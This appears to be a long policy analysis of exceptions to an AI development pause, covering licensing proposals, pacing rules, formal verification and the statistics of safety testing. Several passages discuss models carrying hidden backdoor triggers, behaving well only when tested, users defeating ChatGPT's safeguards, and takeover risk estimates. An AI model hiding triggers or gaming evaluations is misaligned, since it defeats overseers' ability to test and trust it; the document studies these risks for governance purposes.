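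Miotti argues that companies' voluntary policies misplace the burden of proof because they allow development to continue until tests reveal something dangerous. Under his plan, regulators would refuse approval if the evidence were inconclusive. A developer might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He offers these only as illustrations and concedes that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If they don't, regulators could not approve any system at first, and the danger threshold would in practice be a ceiling on development.

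The $100,000 figure is the closest of these to a specification, but it is missing several parts. If skilled attackers charge $200 an hour, $100,000 buys 500 hours of work, so a tester could hire them for that long and see whether they succeed. But the first successful attacker could post the method online, where anyone could use it for free. The drafter would have to decide whether the limit applies to discovering an attack or to using one.

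The exemption for the international laboratory, which Miotti calls MAGIC, applies to an institution rather than a system. Inspectors could easily confirm who was doing the training and where, but they would learn much less about whether the work was safe. MAGIC could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders found the evidence compelling, so people who wanted to proceed would help decide whether to allow it.

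The EU's AI Act already lets developers argue for an exemption, though only from extra duties. Under Article 52, they must argue that their model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the European Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Each request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons.

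An exception to a pause could limit repeat applications by borrowing Article 52's six-month interval and its requirement for new reasons. But Article 52 doesn't include a test that would settle the argument. A developer could cite weak scores to argue that its model lags well behind the most advanced ones, which is relevant to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. That would be a poor reason to lift a prohibition, because a mediocre general model may still be good at one dangerous task.

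Requiring proof before granting permission resembles the way governments approve medicines. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that a simple form of approval regulation, which makes a licence depend on required experiments, would suit frontier AI badly. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that one licensing body could handle so broad a range of risks. A drug company seeks approval for a particular disease and tests its product on people who have it, but a general-purpose model has no comparable set of defined uses. This objection is weaker for narrow systems, since a regulator deciding whether to exempt a weather model could concentrate on the few ways that model might cause harm.

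### Conditions for resuming

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes pausing only work that a test has shown to be dangerous. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify other developers, who would pause theirs. They would then study the capability, build safeguards, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. For example, if one company's model learned to write self-spreading attack software, its rivals would stop similar work but could continue with medical imaging.

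Under the scheme, a company's rivals also pause, so it loses less by reporting a danger than it would if it paused alone. But it would lose even less by testing carelessly and finding nothing. Alaga and Schuett considered several versions of the scheme, including one where a single auditor tests every developer's models and another where the law requires both the tests and the pause. Either would reduce the temptation to test carelessly.

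The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, sets a more demanding exit condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A legislature could measure public support with a referendum. To measure scientific consensus, it would need a list of eligible scientists, a question and a required majority. A vote of 1,000 researchers with a two-thirds rule would be easy to count, but the majority could be wrong, and the result might change if the organisers excluded company employees or added computer security specialists.

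Scher and colleagues suggest that their treaty's restrictions could end after years of success in AI alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, and agreement that alignment methods work for it. They think a halt could last decades.

A record of success is the easiest of these conditions to test. An authority could have one team secretly train a harmful goal into a model, ask other teams to find it, and publish how often they succeeded. During the pause, however, the teams could practise only on permitted models, and a method that always worked on those might fail on the stronger systems developers would build after the pause.

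### Limits on speed and risk

The AI Futures Project, known for its forecasts of AI progress, offers four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The paper describes them as tentative and worked out in less than a week. The simplest is a full pause that requires no model testing. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They could still stockpile data and find cheaper ways to run their models, so progress might be faster after the pause.

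In the second option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% to make its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. They would struggle to distinguish safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, apart from agreed redactions. If it used that share to improve its own models, it would pay for the work and give its rivals the results. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, since either would let them disguise research as work for customers.

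Auditors can measure a share of computing without knowing what a model can do, but the amount of computing in a fixed share grows with the total. A company that quadruples its chips has as much computing for capability research at 5% as it previously had at 20%. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure models' abilities and adjust the percentages, so this option also ultimately needs a capability test.

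The third option would limit how much AI systems can help with AI research. A company could use a model for this work only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Auditors could check a date more easily than a capability, though they would have to decide what counts as AI research and when a constantly updated model has "finished" training. The rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest. A nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one if models were improving slowly, but far behind if they were rapidly improving their own successors.

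The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option, a cap on risk, the best if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which an unregulated rush from fully automated coding to systems that outperform top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40%, which is the combined risk that three companies would reach in about 17 months if each ran a 1% risk every month.

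Even if assessors could demonstrate that a company's risk was below 1%, the cap would permit an enormous total risk. The argument for the cap is that the alternative is worse and that it rewards companies for working more safely, for example by choosing a slower method that people can supervise more easily. The AI Futures Project admits that the cap would also be the easiest option for a malicious government to abuse. Officials could use a pessimistic estimate to punish a company they disliked, and the company would have trouble proving bias. A required split of computing would apply equally to every company.

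In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes a pause but proposes laws that would have some of the same effects. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. If each model had to wait before helping to build its successor, a company could complete at most six such steps a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The nine-month rule would allow four in three years.

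Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called those waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He said nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The words "much more capable" also create a loophole. A developer could improve its model slightly every week and argue that no version was different enough from the previous one to trigger the wait. A drafter could close this loophole by requiring each version to be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

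Another of Amodei's principles comes closer to a verifiable specification. He would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, and he prefers this to a cap on computing power. An agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that the essay does not propose values for them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, would first cover large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, then eventually switch to criteria based on capability.

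### Distance from danger

A harmless model can still leave its owner only months from building a dangerous one. Breakout time is the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to build a dangerous system, starting from the best permitted one. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal applied the idea to bomb material, and a proposal from September 2026 applies it to an AI pause. Regulators would set the permitted level so that the estimated breakout time was at least two to three years. Even if the estimate proved far too high, they would probably still have a year to discover a secret project and stop it.

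Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the effective compute of the best permitted model, where "effective" includes gains from better methods. A secret project that can double its effective compute every four months would need 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months, to close that gap. If the permitted models are good enough at AI research to cut the doubling time to two months, the project would close the same gap in about 13 months. Raising the permitted level can therefore shorten this breakout time in two ways, by narrowing the gap and by speeding up the project's research.

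If someone leaked a better training method, regulators could restore the margin by lowering the permitted level, reducing the number of chips a company may hold, or ordering developers to delete existing models, so a company could not be sure its model would stay legal. Breakout time is also a forecast about a project that regulators may never see, so it cannot serve as the test in a specification. It could still help officials decide where to set the threshold.

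### A worked example: a protein-design model

None of these designs includes a complete specification for an exempt system. Protein-design models are a good test case for writing one. These models propose chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into a chosen shape or do a chosen job. Researchers use the models to look for new antibodies and industrial enzymes. Some are large despite their narrow purpose. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale announced its ESM3 model, the biggest version of which was trained with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A pause with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent the company from training a larger successor unless the drafters made an exception.

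A model limited to proteins can still be dangerous, because a protein that binds to a receptor on human cells might be a medicine or a toxin. An exception for these models must therefore require developers to show that the system is only a protein model and that it gives little extra help with a restricted list of toxins and virus parts.

| Part | Draft exception | What an outsider could check today |
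|---|---|---|
| Property | The model handles only protein sequences and structures, and gives skilled designers little extra help with proteins on a restricted list | The kinds of input and output, by inspecting the model; the extra help, only by experiment |
| Test | Inspectors examine the model and its training data; designers then attempt harmless stand-ins for the restricted proteins, half of them with the model and half with the best tools already public | The files that the developer hands over, but not with certainty that it trained on nothing else |
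| Pass mark | No ordinary text or computer code in the data or outputs; no more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, starting from an untrained model; an increase of less than 5 percentage points in working designs | The data and outputs, by inspection; the computing, largely from records; the increase, in a laboratory |
| Confidence | The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies below 5 points | Yes, with about 445 designs in each group if a tenth work without the model |
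| Conditions | Testers may fine-tune the model on restricted proteins, using 1% of its original training computation, and may connect it to the best permitted chatbot | Yes, but only for methods that the testers know |
| Tester | A public laboratory with clearance to handle the restricted list | The laboratory's independence, once a legislature has appointed one |
| Version | One weights file, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint, on the developer's monitored servers | The fingerprint, yes; whether the servers run only that file, in part |
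| Duration | One year, ending early if the developer retrains the model, if the weights leak, or if a better fine-tuning method appears | The date, yes; a secret copy or retraining might escape notice |

The checks on the model's form require little effort. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that its output vocabulary consists of twenty amino acids and some codes for structure. A model with that vocabulary cannot write a fraudulent email in ordinary text. A developer trying to evade the rules could train it to spell out English in amino-acid letters, so inspectors also examine the training data.

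The design trial is larger but still practical. It needs as many results per group as the pathogen trial described earlier, because the assumed success rate and margin are the same, but a laboratory can make and test hundreds of proteins without recruiting hundreds of beginners. The results would be harder to interpret, because a harmless stand-in may behave differently from the toxin it represents. Also, a model that excels at designing antibodies will probably be good at designing other proteins that bind to receptors, so every useful model would fail if the tasks were badly chosen. Developers can weaken a model in that area by leaving restricted proteins out of its training data. Fine-tuning may restore the ability, so the conditions allow testers to try this.

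Permission would come in two stages. The developer would first submit its data, code and computing budget, and the regulator would decide whether training could begin. After training, the design trial would determine whether anyone could use the model. The developer might therefore pay for training and still be refused. At the rental price assumed earlier, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $4 million, which a drug company might well risk.

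### Objections to pauses and their exceptions

Some critics reject any pause, even one with exceptions. Amodei calls the idea "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can make it safely. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* objects to permanently blocking the release of powerful models because China's best models are only months behind America's and most have publicly available weights. The article also warns that holding back several generations of models would cause chaos when they were released together.

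thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included every relevant party. He also finds no explanation in the essay for the belief that developers can build AI safely. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* blames the race on each company's fear of its competitors, which a rule that bound them all would reduce. As for a pause by the United States alone, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, partly because its companies learn so much from American models. That might be enough for a short pause, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

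Exceptions would preserve some of the benefits that critics of a pause fear losing, such as new medicines. They would also make the pause harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to work out what each large training run is for, whereas under a ban on all large runs, finding one is enough to establish a violation.

Developers would also have reason to describe their work in whatever terms qualified for an exception, until the pause restricted very little. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which category research belongs in. A lot of research fits both. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning makes the model safer, and can also help to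 train a model that reasons better. Common Dreams quotes a warning from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, that under case-by-case regulation companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Drafters could reduce this risk by writing exceptions that do not depend on a company's intentions. Inspectors can check whether a model produces text, when it finished training, or whether a company has published its results. The law could also cap the total computing used under all exceptions. A national allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP a year, for example, would cover three models like the one in the worked example. Neither measure would help where the evidence is a document that the company writes. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

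The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite fear, that the pause would keep expanding. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, he estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so regulators would have to watch more and more people. He adds that no natural line separates AI from other software. An exemption based on size would shrink as regulators lowered the threshold. An exemption based on what a system cannot do would last longer, because a protein model that cannot handle text or code would still lack those abilities if computing became cheaper.

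Permitted models can also change after approval. A new harness can add abilities without retraining, and retraining can be hard to detect. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the level at which MIRI's treaty would require approval. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of full speed would finish in 26 hours.

The worked example deals with this by tying permission to a single file on monitored servers and ending it when the file changes. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and a law could combine the two by making the company report every modification. Neither approach works after a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then alter a copy and the regulator cannot recall it. An exception that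 allowed publication would have to require testing the model on the assumption that the most skilful people outside the company would modify it.

General-purpose models raise another difficulty because their developers cannot reliably list a model's abilities before training it. A supporter of Miotti's plan would say that a developer who cannot predict the result should not start. A less severe option is to grant permission in stages. The developer trains up to a limit, stops for testing, and continues only if the model passes. MIRI's treaty would allow this, since its technical body could ask for copies of the model during training. If the developer stopped each time total computing rose by half, a run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would have six stages, and two weeks of testing after each would add twelve weeks. A dangerous ability could still appear between stops. The final steps of training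 also often produce abilities that a half-trained model doesn't show, so testers would have to put a copy through those steps at each stop before they could trust a good result.

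## What proof and statistics can establish about an AI system

An exception to a pause depends on a finding that a system cannot do some harmful thing, or is very unlikely to. Mathematical proof would give the strongest support for that finding because it covers every possible case, including those no tester thought to try. Testing covers only the cases that testers ran, although statistics can turn a series of clean results into an upper limit on how often the system fails. Both methods rely on assumptions that are hard to satisfy for a general-purpose AI model.

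### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of research programmes that aim to provide proofs that AI systems are safe, or something nearly as strong. Each needs three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks the AI system against both and produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

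Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and controls the valves on a 1,000-litre tank. In the world model, the inlet adds at most 5 litres a second, and the drain removes 20 litres a second but takes up to ten seconds to open. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Engineers add a simple device that overrides the AI system and opens the drain whenever the level reaches 900 litres. The tank can gain at most 50 litres before the drain opens, so the level never passes 950. Engineers can check this proof without understanding how the AI system works.

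Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, an automated search for inputs that fool the system is at level 4, and a proven limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how many of the possible cases it has not covered. They think developers should have to provide such guarantees above some threshold of risk or capability. One advantage for regulators is that developers must write down their assumptions, so outsiders can dispute them.

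*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made a more sweeping proposal, that powerful chips should run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. The idea extends "proof-carrying code", which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. It relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The checker for Metamath, a system that can express most of mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python. A regulator could therefore accept a proof written by an AI system it did not trust.

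Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is sufficient. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence. This is correct for a machine that someone has described completely, but a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with a thousand on-off switches has about 10³⁰¹ states, too many to check one at a time. A usable proof therefore has to exploit some regularity in the design.

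They also expect that the systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would rewrite those methods as ordinary code. Today's frontier models are neural networks, so a law that required proofs of this kind would prohibit all of them until someone rewrote their methods this way.

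### What ARIA's programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

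The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027.

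In mid-2026, ARIA was still building and testing its main product, an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes a drug supply chain project whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the supply process mathematically and identified promising uses. A call for cybersecurity teams ran until 1 July 2026, and ARIA's undated *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the winners as yet to be announced. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations.

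That work has a good precedent. An American military research programme called HACMS used seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, and Ammann reports that such components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A verified firewall limits what an attacker can do to a power station, but it does not establish what a frontier model can do, which a regulator has to know before granting an exception.

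A regulator could still use proofs for narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the system allocating work in a data centre complies with a legal cap on computing. Unlike "dangerous", a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has an exact meaning inside a computer.

### A proof is only as good as its world model

In the tank example, suppose a burst pipe raises the inflow from 5 litres a second to 15. The tank gains 150 litres before the drain opens, and it overflows. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but its premise about the inflow rate is now false.

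Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers the gap between proofs about software and outcomes in the physical world decisive for the most serious AI threats. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal flaws would not cause the software to fail on the lander for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

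Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body together, perhaps over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals he criticises ask narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the proof only has to show that the machine compares every order with the list and rejects the matches. Such a proof is feasible and would be useful, even though it would not cover pathogens the list's compilers did not know about.

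Critics also dispute whether physics is a firm enough foundation. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied to a similar point that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary human experience. Another participant answered that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure without doing experiments. This last point matters more for safety, because a verifier needs reliable models of cells, markets and people, and the laws of physics do not provide them in a usable form.

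Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for a plan of 1,000 steps and 37% for a plan of 10,000. A developer could therefore offer a strong guarantee for a short task and ask for permission again before the next one.

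They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This gives only limited support for guarantees, because the system would need to predict only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The system's model of the world might also consist of billions of numbers that no regulator can interpret.

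Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. A safety case also does this. The reply is a reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not make a proof about an inaccurate model more reliable.

### Harm is hard to define

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier would need a definition of harm to rule harm out. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition in which an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, whether an action counts as harmful depends on how the default is set.

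Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a drug that gives a patient one extra year of life when another drug would have given three. If the default is no treatment, the chatbot has caused no harm, because the patient lives longer than they would have untreated. If the default is standard care, and standard care is the better drug, the chatbot has shortened the patient's life by two years. An example specification in Ammann's thesis compares a system with doing nothing, so the chatbot would pass, though a legislature might well disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

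Drafters can substitute a measurable proxy, such as the number of collisions for a self-driving car. This often works for a system with one job. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safe driving for the whole car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. But a capable system trained to satisfy a proxy may do so in ways that defeat the proxy's purpose. A car could avoid every collision by staying parked, and a chatbot could avoid harmful advice by refusing to answer medical questions.

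### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have proved useful facts about neural networks, but mostly about small networks or small sets of inputs. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), examined 45 networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, most of the networks would never advise that the way was clear. Each network had 300 units that switch on or off depending on the input, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. The verifier ruled out large groups of these combinations at once.

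Each of those networks has about 13,000 parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is nearly eight million times larger. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports the same difficulty for simplified forms of "semantic self-verification", which roughly means a system checking the meaning of its own output.

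Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only local properties. A typical result is that no tiny change to the pixels in one photograph of a stop sign will make the network label it differently. The equivalent for a language model might cover every way of replacing words in one 20-word request with synonyms. If each word has five synonyms, the proof would cover 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions of that request. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different requests of 20 tokens, and an attacker can choose any of them.

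Ammann's thesis acknowledges that direct proof may be out of reach even for a neural network that controls a power grid. ARIA is interested in certificates, mathematical objects that establish a property and are much easier to check than to find. Engineers have long used one kind to prove stability. If some quantity, comparable to the height of a ball in a bowl, always falls until the system reaches a safe state, the system must settle there. An AI tool can search for a suitable quantity, and a small trusted program can check it. This method suits a power grid because engineers can describe its safe states by voltage and frequency. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity for a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

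Some guarantees about very large networks are easy to prove because they depend on how the software is built. For the protein-design model in the earlier example, a short proof about the last stage of the program establishes that it can output only twenty amino-acid symbols and some structural codes, whatever its parameters are. The proof would not exclude a toxin, since a toxin is also a string of amino acids. Limits on inputs, outputs and connections are therefore better suited to provable exceptions than limits on what the outputs might be used for.

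Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. The published results support that view. Proof works well for software with a precisely defined purpose, but so far it has provided little evidence about the abilities of frontier models.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a particular property. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack. It therefore rules out a checker that a legislature could use to determine whether each program is safe.

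No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send an email. Suppose one could. For any program P that cannot send email, we could write a new program that runs P and then sends one. The new program sends an email exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict and is always right, but it permits one that sometimes answers "not proved". It also leaves open the possibility of proving that a particular program is safe. For example, anyone can read a program that adds two numbers and stops, and verify that it never sends an email. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the theorem among the results that it says make "absolute control" of general-purpose AI impossible, but that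 claim is broader than what the theorem proves.

In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro said he wants to verify only software that its designers have built to be verified, not arbitrary software. A programmer can limit how often each loop repeats, separate the parts that handle dangerous equipment, and write the proof along with the code. Another participant, who supports the method, agreed that a program could carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But he saw no way to prove that it would never trigger an unknown flaw in a database somewhere on the internet, since that would require a description of every system it might affect.

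*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) derives related impossibility results from strict mathematical definitions of safety and trust, and notes that real deployments could rely on practical definitions instead. A law can similarly avoid the problem by requiring the developer to supply a proof and the regulator to refuse any system without one. The regulator then only has to check proofs, but it will also refuse some safe systems because their developers could not prove them safe.

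Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network that computes one answer in a fixed number of steps, though verifying the network may still take impractically long. The theorem becomes relevant when a harness lets the model write and run its own programs, because questions about what the combined system will eventually do can then be as hard as questions about any program.

### What a clean test record can show

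Without a proof, a regulator has to rely on trials. If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, passing all *n* trials rules out that value of *p* at 95% confidence.

Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 ÷ *p*. Equivalently, *n* trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The last column of the table assumes that each trial takes an hour and that a thousand copies of the system run at once.

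| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 340 years |

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour. Even a rate of one failure per million requests may be too high for a popular AI service, because a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

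Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of such a record, so the record supports their conclusion with 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention.

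A developer can still prove the limit after a single failure, but needs more trials. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 470 trials, compared with 300 if there are no failures. The drafters have to choose the permitted number of failures in advance, or a developer could keep testing until the average looked good. If the developer repairs the fault, the count should restart at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

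### When the calculation stops working

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions resemble conditions of use. Testers can meet both assumptions reasonably well for a batch of light bulbs, but less easily for AI systems, because the systems and the people who use them adapt to circumstances.

Suppose testers write 30 requests for help with a cyberattack and produce 100 slightly reworded versions of each. If the system fails none of the 3,000 trials and the trials are independent, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the system always treats the versions of a request alike, the testers have really run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. Drafters can reduce this problem by counting distinct tasks rather than attempts, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are distinct.

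Attackers undermine the assumption about test conditions because they deliberately search for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A failure that almost never occurs in random testing can become common once someone publishes a way to trigger it.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an extreme case. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a particular password of 12 random letters and digits. The chance of guessing the password in one attempt is about one in 3 × 10²¹. Three billion random trials would therefore almost certainly find nothing, although the person who knows the password can trigger the behaviour every time.

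A model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case it will pass however many trials it is given. Suppose a regulator initially believes that a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of failing in 1% of all cases, and a 10% chance of behaving well only during tests. After 300 clean trials, the chance of ordinary faultiness falls to about 0.5%. The chance that the model behaves well only during tests rises slightly, to 11%, because ordinary faultiness has become less likely. More trials of the same kind would not reduce that 11%.

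Conditions can also change after a test, even if the test was conducted honestly and the system did not deceive its testers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them, which would make earlier safety records misleading. An AI system that remembers past conversations, or that its developer retrains every week, can drift from the version testers examined.

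Testing the parts of a system separately can take far fewer trials than testing the whole. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. Testing each filter takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, compared with three million for the pair. But if developers trained both filters on the same examples, an unusual phrase may get past both. If the second filter misses a tenth of the requests that get past the first, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the errors were independent. Separate tests of each filter cannot show that their errors are independent, so the developer has to supply other evidence.

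### Small risks over many months

A limit on the probability of failure also needs to specify a time period. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% each month, the chance of avoiding one for a year is 0.99¹², or 88.6%, so the annual risk is 11.4%. The cumulative risk reaches 45% after five years and passes 50% in the sixth year. This is the arithmetic behind the AI Futures Project's proposed monthly cap, described earlier. To keep the annual risk at 1%, a regulator would have to hold the monthly risk to about 0.084%.

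A company's track record alone could hardly show that it was meeting the 1% cap. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the company would need 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe, and its models would have changed completely in that time. Assessors would have to estimate the risk from a theory of how a catastrophe might happen, and their estimate would depend on that theory just as a proof depends on its world model.

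### Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

A test also makes mistakes about individual systems. Suppose 100 developers each apply for an exception for one system, 10 of the systems are unsafe, and the test is right 90% of the time for safe and unsafe systems alike. It rejects nine of the unsafe systems and approves one. It approves 81 of the safe systems and rejects nine. Half of the 18 rejections are mistakes, and one of the 82 approved systems is unsafe.

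If a regulator moves the pass mark to approve fewer unsafe systems, it will reject more safe ones, and vice versa. To measure this trade-off, suppose the test gives each system a danger score, and the scores of safe and unsafe systems form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The regulator approves every system that scores below the pass mark. The figures are averages, so 0.1 means one unsafe approval in every ten groups of applicants.

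| Pass mark | Unsafe systems approved, out of 10 | Safe systems refused, out of 90 | Share of approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 4 | 2.3% |
| As in the example | 1 | 9 | 1.2% |
| Strict | 0.5 | 16 | 0.7% |
| Very strict | 0.1 | 37 | 0.2% |

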